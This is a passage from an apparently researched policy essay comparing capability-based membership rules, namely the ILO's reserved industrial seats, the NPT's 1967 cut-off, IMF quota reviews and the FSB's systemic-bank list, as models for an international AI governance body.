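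The other choice was how to combine the indicators, and the committee studying the problem offered two methods. One added up the index numbers above, and the other added up each state's rank on each indicator. India was eighth by index numbers but eleventh by ranks, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands. Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between states. In merchant shipping, for instance, which counted double, India trailed Sweden by only five points out of 100 but by eight places.

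India's delegates called the ranking method "hopelessly unscientific". They ridiculed its ratios by imagining a model state in a Geneva garden, with two inhabitants, one of them an industrial worker, and hardly any room for a railway. They said the committee's grading would make it the fourth most important industrial state in the world.

The other claimants also argued from self-interest. Switzerland defended relative development as a criterion and cited its record in labour law. Poland, which had little coastline, wanted to drop the merchant fleet as a criterion and supplied new statistics that ranked it eighth. An AI developer does much the same when it publishes the benchmarks on which its models do best.

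The League and the ILO had hoped an expert would end the argument. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed eight new indicators, including migration, foreign trade and the value of production. The committee, made up of four members of the Governing Body and two League officials, thought his system was the most scientific available. But too few countries could supply the data, so in May 1922 it recommended keeping the seven indicators used in 1919.

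### The Council's decision of 1922

The League Council settled the question in September 1922, naming Germany, Belgium, Canada, France, Britain, India, Italy and Japan as the eight states of chief industrial importance. Switzerland lost its seat, and so did Denmark, which had been occupying the United States' seat.

One objection was that Britain had gained the most. The New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922) reported that the Empire now had three of the eight seats, and that France had supported Poland's claim. France had raised the same worry inside the Council. Arthur Balfour, the British representative, replied that India and Canada managed their own economic affairs and labour laws. This fairly described Canada, but not India, whose delegation a British minister had chosen. The French representative eventually gave way, conceding that ordinary people would think India a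 greater industrial state than Sweden.

India's complaints to the ILO had failed. The League Council also put the case off in 1920, but it finally gave India a seat. This is some evidence for letting an outside arbiter control a capability-based list, since sitting members have little reason to vote one of themselves out. But the Council wasn't neutral. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sat on it and also held seats among the ILO's eight, while Switzerland didn't sit on it. The Council also had two sets of results from the same data, and only the index numbers put India in the top eight, so on the official figures it could just as well have admitted Sweden.

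The ILO's director, Albert Thomas, denied that the Council had the right to decide the matter, and within weeks some members tried to undo the result. A commission on constitutional reform proposed reducing the reserved seats to six and naming the states: Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States. Nobody seriously disputed those six, so the plan would have ended the quarrels over the last two places. It would also have replaced the capability test with a fixed list and removed India and Canada a month after they had won their seats. India and Canada defeated the plan with British support, and the conference voted 62 to 8 to keep eight seats.

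### New indicators in 1935

The ILO did not have to review the list on a set schedule, unlike the International Monetary Fund, which must regularly review its voting shares. All eight states kept their seats for twelve years. Then the United States and the Soviet Union joined in the autumn of 1934. Both plainly belonged among the eight, so two of the existing members had to give up their seats.

Von Gretschaninow writes that the ILO's staff then recalculated the scores with the 1922 indicators and found that India and Italy were the two weakest members. Removing India would have deprived Britain of a vote it could largely direct. Italy was a great power with a permanent seat on the League Council, and officials feared the political consequences of removing it.

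The staff therefore drew up four new indicators, all of them totals: a state's contribution to the League's budget, the size of its industry, the value of its foreign trade and its working population. On this basis India and Italy stayed in the top eight, while Belgium dropped to thirteenth and Canada also fell out.

Four officers of the Governing Body examined the proposal before it went to a vote. The senior government representative among them was Italian, and his deputy, Walter Riddell, was Canadian. Riddell dissented, arguing that the Governing Body had no power to change the list and that a fair measure needed ratios as well as totals. On 31 January 1935 the Governing Body discussed the proposal in secret and approved the new list by 24 votes to one. Belgium's delegate said that his government would give up its seat for the good of the organisation. The two states that lost their seats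 could attend without a vote until the next election in 1937.

The old indicators did have faults. They ignored farming, although an international court had ruled in 1922 that farm labour was within the ILO's remit. Von Gretschaninow accepted this criticism but thought the new indicators went too far in favour of populous countries. He objected most strongly that officials had seen an unwelcome result and then looked for measures that would produce a different one. He wanted independent experts to set general criteria without regard to any particular case, and a separate body to apply them.

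Independent experts would probably have helped in 1935, but the choice would still not have been purely technical. Even an expert like Gini had to decide whether to count farm workers. Choosing the indicators before anybody knew the scores would have helped more. That is difficult for a long-lived body, because measures become outdated, and by the time they need replacing everyone can work out who would gain. An AI body would have this problem more often, since its benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

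### Did political alignment choose the members?

The political scientist Christina Davis argues in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that international organisations select members much as social clubs do, letting in friends and keeping out rivals. She gathered the membership rules of more than three hundred organisations and found this even in some that present themselves as universal or dealing with narrow technical issues. In her account, geopolitical alignment can matter more than a candidate's policies or merits.

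Political interests seem to explain much of the ILO's history. Britain supported India and gained a friendly vote, and the United States opposed India for that reason. France backed Poland, its ally since 1921. Canada may be the clearest example from 1919. It ranked fourth in the later calculation, or fifth if the United States is added, but the committee left it out when American hostility to extra British votes was at its height. The missing data could also explain that omission, but not the events of 1935.

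Political alignment explains less about the states with the largest economies. Germany got a seat in 1919, just after losing the war, when many governments treated it as an outcast. The Soviet Union got one in 1935, though it was not on friendly terms with the states that voted it in. Both economies were so large that almost any indicator would have included them. Alignment mattered for the last two or three places, where a change of method could reverse the order.

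India's case only partly fits Davis's argument. Its powerful patron got it a hearing, but it also ranked eighth on one of the two official methods. Poland also had a patron but lost its bid. Since India's political support and its score both favoured giving it a seat, the case doesn't show which of them was enough. Davis's argument is also mainly about entry to an organisation, whereas India was already a member of the ILO and wanted a better seat. Her findings do suggest that an AI body with a capability test would still face pressure to favour allies, especially when candidates are close to the threshold.

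### From eight seats to ten

For the next decade, new members got in mostly because others left the ILO. Canada took Germany's place in 1935, Belgium took Italy's in 1939, and the Netherlands took the Soviet Union's in 1944, according to the US State Department. China replaced Japan. After these changes, the eight were Belgium, Canada, China, France, India, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States.

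In 1954 an amendment to the ILO's constitution raised the number of seats for these states from eight to ten. West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had all returned by then, and the extra seats meant that fewer existing members lost theirs. Gidney reports that in 1983 the ILO replaced its other indicators with gross domestic product (GDP) at market exchange rates, another measure of total size. Critics objected that market exchange rates ignore differences in purchasing power and so make poorer countries' economies look smaller than they are.

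The current ten are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. Four of these were not on the 1919 list, so the test has let rising economies in. The reserved seats have also become a smaller share of the government seats. They were eight of twelve in 1919, and the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* now sets them at ten of 28. The ILO made room for other states mainly by adding elected seats, which reduced the privileged members' weight but took nothing else from them.

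The League Council no longer exists, and no outside arbiter has replaced it. Under the current constitution, the Governing Body draws up the list "as occasion requires", after an impartial committee has considered the question. A state that objects can appeal to the ILO's annual conference, where every member is represented. The committee and the right of appeal partly provide the separation that von Gretschaninow wanted, but the Governing Body still makes the first decision about its own membership and chooses when to make it.

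In spring 2026 the Governing Body agreed to redetermine the list of states of chief industrial importance, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). It asked for a proposal on appointing a committee of experts and put the decision on its agenda for November. Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026) reports that the November session re-elected the Director-General, but doesn't mention the list. The lowest places are likely to be the contested ones, as they were in 1922. Brazil, Canada and Russia have had economies of similar size in recent years, so the result could depend on which year's exchange rates the experts use.

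### The amendment that would abolish the seats

In 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment that would end the reserved seats. It would double the government seats to 56 and have the governments of four regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe) fill them by election. The ILO's *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment* (2026) describes the aim as a fairer and more inclusive governance structure.

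Forty years later the amendment is still not in force. A letter from the ILO (2025) to Estonia enclosed a list of ratifications headed "not in force", and the organisation was still campaigning for more in June 2026. Under Article 36 of the ILO's constitution, an amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the members have ratified or accepted it, including at least five of the ten states of chief industrial importance. With 187 members, two-thirds means 125.

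Abolishing the reserved seats requires the consent of half the ten states that hold them, so those states have a collective veto. If six of them do nothing, the seats survive even if all 177 other members ratify. By contrast, removing Switzerland from the group in 1922 took a single decision by the League Council, which Switzerland had no power to stop.

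## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed date of 1967

The ILO has redrawn its list several times, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has kept the same five privileged states since it opened for signature in 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no state can qualify by doing so later. The ILO's ten have seats on a council, while the NPT's five have a legal status that lets them keep their weapons and block changes to the treaty.

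### Why 1 January 1967

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Russia later took the Soviet Union's place.

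This is a narrow test of capability, because a state with the design, the material or even a finished bomb didn't qualify unless it had exploded a bomb. The test also counts only past explosions, so a state that dismantled its whole arsenal would still be a nuclear-weapon state. But applying it required no inspectors or statisticians, because everyone already knew which states had exploded a bomb.

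The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the negotiations in Geneva and put the definition of a nuclear-weapon state into their draft of 24 August 1967. In its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the U.S. Department of State told other governments that the definition was meant to prevent any increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. The *Aide-Memoire* called the date appropriate because late in 1966 the UN General Assembly had appealed to all states to do nothing during the talks that would encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. A 1999 history by the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, available in translation from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, adds that the definition responded to a suggestion during the talks that would have allowed a state that built a bomb later to move into the nuclear category.

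The date was already almost eight months past when the draft appeared, so no government could rush to test a bomb in time. China first tested a nuclear device in October 1964, and the next new state to explode one, India, did so in May 1974. Any date in the nine and a half years between those tests would have produced the same five states.

### What each side promised

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
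|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May keep them, but must not transfer them or help others to acquire them | Must not make, receive or seek help in making them |
| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on peaceful nuclear activities |
| Nuclear energy (Article IV) | A right to it, and a duty to cooperate with others if able | The same |
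| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | The same |

The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, contained no duty to disarm. In September 1967 Mexico proposed a duty that listed particular steps, including the destruction of existing weapons. According to Timerbaev, the American and Soviet co-chairs used the Mexican text as a model but left out the list of steps. Romania then asked for concrete measures within five years, and the Soviet Union refused. The two strongest nuclear powers therefore largely wrote the terms of their own obligation.

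France and China, which also had nuclear weapons, stayed out of the treaty in 1968 and joined only in 1992, as VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) records. American officials had expected China to refuse. In May 1964 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed going ahead without China, and his agency warned that insisting on Chinese participation would make any agreement impossible, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018).

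The NPT operated for 22 years without two of the five nuclear-weapon states, which counts against the main argument for capability-based membership, that an agreement needs the consent of every holder. The treaty could operate without them because it required very little of the holders and placed most of its restrictions on everyone else. An agreement to pause AI training would restrict the holders themselves, so it couldn't leave out two of the leading five.

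### Who can change the list

Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. The same combination must ratify it before it takes effect. Even then it binds only the parties that ratify it, a limit that Romania proposed in October 1967. Any one of the five can therefore keep the 1967 date in place by voting against an amendment or not ratifying it. At the ILO, by contrast, six of the ten privileged states must withhold ratification to keep their seats.

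The treaty did contain one decision that no party could veto, which was how long it would last. The 1967 draft gave it unlimited duration, but Italy wanted a fixed term. Australia's prime minister objected to giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The final text provided for a conference 25 years after entry into force, which would decide by simple majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

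The conference could decide only how long the treaty would last, so it could not have moved the 1967 date. But extending it for fixed periods would have let the other parties threaten to end the treaty unless the five disarmed faster or accepted new terms. After 1995 they had only the review conferences, which are held roughly every five years and can't amend the treaty.

Canada spent about a decade trying to strengthen this process. *Overcoming the NPT's "institutional deficit"* describes Canada's proposals for annual meetings, a standing body of past, present and future chairs, and extraordinary meetings. They attracted support, but also opposition from governments less interested in being held to account. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) recounts how the reviews of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In May 2026 the issue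 was Iran. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. These failures had immediate causes other than the 1967 date, but they leave the parties without a working forum in which to question it.

### The states that came too late

| State | How it came to have weapons | Position under the treaty |
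|---|---|---|
| Israel | Secretly able to build a bomb by about 1967; has never acknowledged having one | Never joined |
| India | Tests in 1974 and 1998 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | Tests in 1998 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Built six bombs without testing any; dismantled them | Joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Had Soviet weapons on their territory in 1991; gave them up | Joined in the 1990s as non-nuclear-weapon states |
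| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

No country has become a sixth nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel could join only by giving up their weapons, unless the definition were amended, which would require the agreement of all five existing nuclear-weapon states.

India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion, but other governments responded by making nuclear weapons harder to build. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that exporting countries drew up a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership of the treaty rose from 97 states at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990.

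On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had formed in reaction to India's nuclear test, agreed to exempt India from its main rule and allow nuclear trade with it. India had neither joined the treaty nor given up its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* calls India a "de facto nuclear-weapon state". Weiss's *India and the NPT* interprets the exemption and the related American agreement as formal resignation to the reality of India's arsenal, but notes that India still doesn't count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India had not joined the group either, and Carranza (2016) thought its prospects of doing so were already dim.

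So the suppliers gave India much of the practical benefit of recognition without changing the list. This was probably easier than amending the treaty, but India did not take on the obligations that go with the status. Ernie Regehr, a Canadian disarmament specialist, objected to recognising India, Pakistan and Israel without requiring them to disarm, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. He wanted them to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests and to freeze production of bomb material under verification.

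Pakistan shows why it matters when a nuclear-armed state is outside the treaty. The network of A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's weapons programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to give such help, but Pakistan was not a party. A treaty obligation might not have stopped the smuggling, but it would have made the Pakistani state answerable for it.

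### A permanent rank or a successful barrier

Critics say the date made a temporary lead permanent. China tested its first bomb 26 months before the cut-off and India seven years after it, and those test dates have fixed their legal positions for almost sixty years. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* argues that the treaty stopped new states from getting nuclear weapons but legitimised larger arsenals for the states that already had them. By Robichaud's count, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, two decades after they promised to negotiate disarmament.

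India's motives were less principled than its speeches. Its negotiator M. A. Husain denounced an American plan to supply peaceful nuclear explosions commercially as "atomic apartheid". Yet the archival papers in IDSA's *NPT@50* suggest that the government had decided to reject the treaty before the superpowers finished their joint draft. It wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, now that China had one. Officials told India's UN delegate to vote for stronger disarmament clauses but then call them insufficient. Husain admitted privately that disarmament measures would be hard to justify in a treaty about the spread of weapons. None of this makes the complaint about unequal treatment wrong, but India might have lost much of its interest in it if a later cut-off had included India among the nuclear-weapon states.

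Defenders point to forecasts from 1963. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually did, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which weren't on the list. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

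The treaty was only partly responsible for the outcome. Robichaud compares it in its early years to a white picket fence, and attributes the outcome to American and Soviet protection of allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb. The treaty helped create that norm. But no comparable treaty has had a movable date, so nobody can separate the effect of the fixed date from the effects of these other factors.

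### The incentive objection to a movable list

The defenders' argument applies to any dynamic membership, meaning one that admits new holders as they appear. It has four premises.

1. Recognition as a member is worth something to a state, apart from the capability itself.
2. Under a movable rule, acquiring the capability is a way to win recognition.
3. Some states are undecided enough for this extra reward to change their decision.
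4. Each new holder adds to the danger that the body exists to reduce.

If all four are true, a movable rule makes the problem worse. Let *B* be what a state gains from the capability itself, *C* the cost of acquiring it, *R* the value of recognition and *p* the chance that acquisition leads to recognition. The state goes ahead if

*B* + *pR* > *C*.

A fixed date sets *p* to zero. A movable one tips every state for which *B* lies between *C* − *pR* and *C*.

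The first premise depends on what members get. The NPT gives recognized nuclear-weapon states privileges and puts most of the burdens on other states, so *R* is positive, and India has sought that status. An AI body might instead impose inspections and training limits only on its members. *R* could then be negative, and a developer would have a reason to stay just below the threshold or hide how capable its models were.

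A fixed date also doesn't reduce *p* to zero in practice. India obtained its trade exemption 34 years after its first test, and another government could conclude that it would eventually get one too. But Pakistan tested weapons in the same month as India in 1998 and received no exemption. India's size and its value as a partner to the United States probably mattered more than its weapons.

The third premise is the hardest to support for nuclear weapons. Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto spoke of eating grass or leaves to pay for the bomb, and a diplomatic title seems unlikely to have changed that decision. Recognition may have mattered more to countries with less to fear, such as Sweden or Australia. AI companies already spend enormous sums in pursuit of revenue, and a seat would add little to that incentive. A seat could more plausibly influence a government deciding whether to subsidise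 a national developer, especially if it came with a veto.

Nearly everyone accepts the fourth for nuclear weapons, but AI developers disagree about it. The companies that signed Nvidia's open letter in July 2026 argued that wide access to models helps defenders. It also depends on what "holding" means. If possessing a model's weights were enough, a state could qualify by downloading Kimi K3, which would add a member but hardly any danger, since the file is already public. If the body instead admitted states within six months of the leader, it would reward speed, and the objection would be strongest.

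An AI governance body could follow the NPT's example by choosing a past cutoff date at each revision, but this would work only once, because governments would then expect another revision and prepare for it. The NPT's date discourages latecomers only as long as they believe it will never move. That belief is reasonable because each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment. Critics condemn this entrenchment, but the deterrence that defenders value depends on it.

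### How far AI resembles the bomb

Several AI company leaders have asked for an international agency modelled on the IAEA, and some treaty proposals would control chips much as the NPT system controls bomb material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison for three reasons. AI is useful in almost every industry, it requires no input as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium, and its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude bomb changes a state's position.

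The last of these would make a fixed date unworkable. Any cut-off within a period of nearly ten years would have given the treaty the same five nuclear states. By contrast, the absolute list drawn from Epoch's scores grew from one developer to seven in the eight months to April 2026, so choosing a date in those months would have meant deciding which particular companies to include.

Nuclear capability is less binary than this suggests. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge, and in the 1960s Australian officials were confident they could make one at short notice. The treaty created a sharp line by counting only explosions. An AI body could also choose a visible event, such as the release of a model that passes a certain test. It would then have the NPT's problem with Israel, which built a weapon without openly testing it. A laboratory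 can likewise keep its best model unreleased, and training produces no seismic signal that would reveal it.

The sources disagree most about inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the one important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is the need for scarce physical inputs, with advanced chips comparable to enriched uranium. Robichaud also thinks computing power is the most likely point of control. AI Frontiers replies that smugglers already get advanced chips into China and that better algorithms reduce the need for them. Both sides are partly right. Chips limit who can train the next frontier model, but the computing power needed for a fixed level of AI performance falls steeply every year, whereas a bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945.

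Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, defends a looser version of the analogy. He thinks AI governance can borrow the stigma attached to nuclear weapons, the networks of experts who designed safeguards, and the Cold War practice of reducing risks through reciprocal steps. These are reasonable lessons, but none requires a list of recognised holders, let alone a fixed one. Klyman and Piliero also prefer agreements about conduct, such as the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained how the two navies behaved, whatever ships each had.

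The NPT's bargain would be particularly hard to copy for AI because of AI's commercial value. A country that gave up the bomb lost no industry, and the treaty could offer it help with nuclear power in return. Reactors can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, the materials used in weapons. Klyman and Piliero find no such line between peaceful and dangerous uses in AI, where a model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone make a nerve agent. States that agreed not to build frontier models would give up a major source of income, and the most likely compensation would be access to the members' models. The US government suspended foreigners' access to two such models in June 2026, so a state offered that exchange would have good reason to want its own models.

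## Scheduled revision: IMF voting shares and the yearly list of systemic banks

Two financial institutions work to a timetable, whereas the ILO revises its list at irregular intervals and the NPT never revises its own. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, must review its members' voting shares at least every five years. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list every November of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy. The IMF's shares have hardly moved since 2016, while the FSB moves banks up, down, on or off its list almost every year.

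### How an IMF quota becomes votes

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, a sum of money based broadly on its place in the world economy. The IMF says the quota determines the maximum a member must contribute, how much it can normally borrow and how many votes it has. In this case the capability is economic weight, and a member "holds" it if the output, trade and reserves are its own.

The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its unit of account. Every member gets the same number of basic votes, currently about 1,460, plus one vote for each 100,000 SDRs of quota. China's quota of about 30.5 billion SDRs therefore gives it roughly 305,000 votes. Including its basic votes, China has 6.1% of the total, while the United States has 16.5%.

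Changing any member's quota requires 85% of the votes and that member's consent, according to the IMF's account of its quota reviews. The United States can therefore block any change alone, since the other members together have only 83.5%. No other country can do this at the IMF, whereas any of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to that treaty. The members of the European Union could block a change if they voted together, and so could the ten BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. But a blocking vote only preserves the existing shares, so it is of little use to countries that want larger ones.

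### What the formula gives China

The IMF's staff calculate what each member's share would be under a formula agreed in 2008. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, separates this calculated share from the actual share, which members negotiate. The formula is

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)ᴷ.

Each variable is the country's percentage of the world total. GDP is weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from abroad. Variability measures how much those receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a sign of how likely the country is to need a loan. The exponent *K*, set at 0.95, slightly reduces the largest shares and raises the smallest. The staff then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

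The IMF (2025) has updated its quota data through 2023. In round figures for the last years of data, China had about 18% of world GDP on the blended measure, 10% of openness and a quarter of reserves. These contribute 9, 3 and 1.25 points. Variability is harder to estimate from outside, but a share between 5 and 10% would add about one point. The total is a little over 14, which the exponent reduces to between 13 and 14%. China's actual quota share is 6.4%, less than half the formula's result.

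Closing that gap would put the American veto in danger. If China's quota rose to 13.5% of the new total while every other quota stayed the same, China's quota would grow by about 130% and the total by about 8%. The American share of the votes would fall to around 15.2%, even with no cut to the American quota. If other under-represented countries then gained quotas worth another 2% of today's total, the United States would drop below 15% and lose its veto.

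### What the reviews have done

| Review | Agreed | Total quotas | Shares | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteenth | December 2010 | Doubled | More than six points moved between members; China rose from 4.0 to 6.4% | January 2016 |
| Fifteenth | February 2020 | No change | No change | – |
| Sixteenth | December 2023 | To rise by 50% | No change | Not in force by mid-October 2026 |
| Seventeenth | Due in 2028 | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | – |

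The IMF's founding articles require the Board of Governors, on which every member sits, to review members' shares every five years and to propose an adjustment "if it deems it appropriate". A review that changes nothing, as in 2020, still complies. The schedule forces members to discuss the shares, but if they can't agree, the old shares continue.

The 2010 reform shows that agreement among governments may not be enough either. The Obama administration had helped negotiate it, but American law requires Congress to approve an increase in the country's quota, and Congress didn't do so until December 2015. The accompanying amendment on the IMF's board took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the vote. By then the economic data behind the new shares were nearly a decade old.

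The delay to the 2010 reform suggests that under consent rules, when one member's agreement is indispensable, revision also depends on that member's domestic disputes, including ones unrelated to who deserves a larger share. Many in Congress objected to the money or to the IMF's lending. Simple entrenchment doesn't explain the delay, because the reform cut the American share of the votes only from about 16.7 to 16.5%, so the veto was never at risk, and the largest losses fell on European countries.

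The 2023 review left shares unchanged by raising every quota in the same proportion. Governors approved the increase without the reallocation that many countries had demanded, and the vote wasn't unanimous, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. The increase has not yet taken effect because members with 85% of total quotas must first consent in writing (IMF 2025). The United States alone has more than 17%, enough to block it. The IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline for consent, most recently in May 2026, when it moved the deadline to 15 November (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

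Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase within the year. In mid-October, almost three years after a decision that reduced no member's influence, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to secure that approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

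### The talks on a new formula

Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* argues for realignment on the grounds that emerging and developing economies, including China, produce 60% of world GDP but have 40% of the votes. Their share of GDP would be considerably lower at market exchange rates. There is a gap on either measure, but its size depends partly on the method used, as India's rank did in the ILO's calculations of 1921.

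Members have agreed to develop a new formula, but not on what should go into it. In April 2026 they settled on general principles for the talks, published as the *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (IMF, 2026). Under these principles, quota shares should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy" and protect the poorest members, but a review should also avoid "excessive change" in any member's share, up or down. China gained 2.4 percentage points in the 2010 reform, the largest realignment in decades. At that rate it would need three reviews, or about fifteen years on the normal schedule, to reach the share that the present formula already gives it.

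The principles let every side keep its position. Bessent wants any realignment to be based on members' places in the world economy and a new formula. He also wants future reviews to start with whether the IMF needs more money, and he says it has enough. If so, there may be no general quota increase, which would make shifting shares much harder because members would have to raise quotas for only some members or ask others to accept cuts.

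BRICS finance ministers want a "meaningful quota realignment" as soon as possible, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026). They also oppose giving any credit in the formula for voluntary financial contributions. Such credit would favour rich countries that lend to the IMF beyond their quotas, so the dispute over the formula is again about which countries gain. According to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026), by October the IMF was exploring a version that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. Because shares must add up to 100 percent, protecting small members and raising the shares of China and India would reduce those of richer countries, mostly the United States and European countries.

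### How a bank gets onto the FSB's list

After the financial crisis of 2008, governments wanted the largest banks to hold more capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. To identify these banks, the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, designed a score that the FSB has used since 2011 to name global systemically important banks. The score combines thirteen indicators in five equally weighted categories.

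- Size is the bank's total exposures.
- Interconnectedness covers what it lends to and borrows from other financial firms, and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability measures services that others would struggle to replace, such as processing payments and holding assets for investors.
- Complexity covers derivatives, assets that are hard to value and securities held for trading.
- Cross-border activity is its claims and liabilities outside its home country.

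For each indicator, the Basel Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. It then takes a weighted average of the results and expresses the score in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank that scores 130 or more is on the list.

A bank with 2% of the sample's size, 1% of its interconnectedness, 1.5% of its substitutability, 1% of its complexity and 1.5% of its cross-border activity would average 1.4%, or 140 basis points, so the FSB would list it. If the bank sold enough derivatives to cut its share of complexity to 0.4%, its score would fall to 128 and the FSB would not list it.

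Listed banks fall into five groups, or buckets, with higher capital requirements for higher scores. The 2026 list came out on 25 November. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), by the Chinese business news company Yicai (第一财经), reports that the list contains the same 29 banks as the year before.

| Bucket | Score (basis points) | Extra capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
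| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5 | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0 | Sixteen, including Bank of Communications, Deutsche Bank and MUFG |

For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets (assets counted more heavily the riskier they are), each percentage point of additional capital is $10 billion, so the bank must hold an extra $10 billion in bucket 1 and $25 billion in bucket 4. Banks on the list also need extra debt that can absorb losses if they fail, and they face closer supervision.

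### Who has come and gone

In 2025 Bank of America and China's ICBC moved up a bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down (FSB, 2025). In 2026 BNP Paribas moved up and Japan's MUFG moved down. In both years the main cause was a change in the complexity of the banks' business.

Entries and exits are rarer. The most recent were in 2023, when China's Bank of Communications joined the list and Italy's UniCredit left it, as did Credit Suisse, which UBS had taken over. A bank that leaves can return. The French group BPCE left in 2017, in the round of changes covered by GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks*, and returned the next year.

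China had one bank on the first yearly list of systemic banks in 2011. It had four by 2015 and has had five since 2023. Nobody had to vote for these additions or persuade another country to give up a place. China's IMF quota share changed once in the years after the first list came out, and countries had agreed to that change before the list existed.

The list has also stayed short, with 29 banks in 2011 and never more than 30. The cut-off is a share of the sample's total, so a bank that grows only as fast as its rivals doesn't raise its score, and a cut-off of 1.3% can never admit more than 76 banks. A fixed amount of assets would have brought in more banks each year as the industry grew, much as an AI compute threshold covers more models unless somebody updates it. An AI body could copy the method by listing developers with more than a certain share of the world's AI computing or usage.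 But it would catch few small laboratories with one dangerous model, because a share measures a developer's weight in the industry, not what its models can do.

The FSB's timetable would be too slow for AI. The 2026 list uses data from the end of 2025, and its capital requirements apply from January 2028. This two-year lag works for banks because their scores change slowly, but AI developers' scores change too quickly for it.

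### A seat that people want and a label they don't

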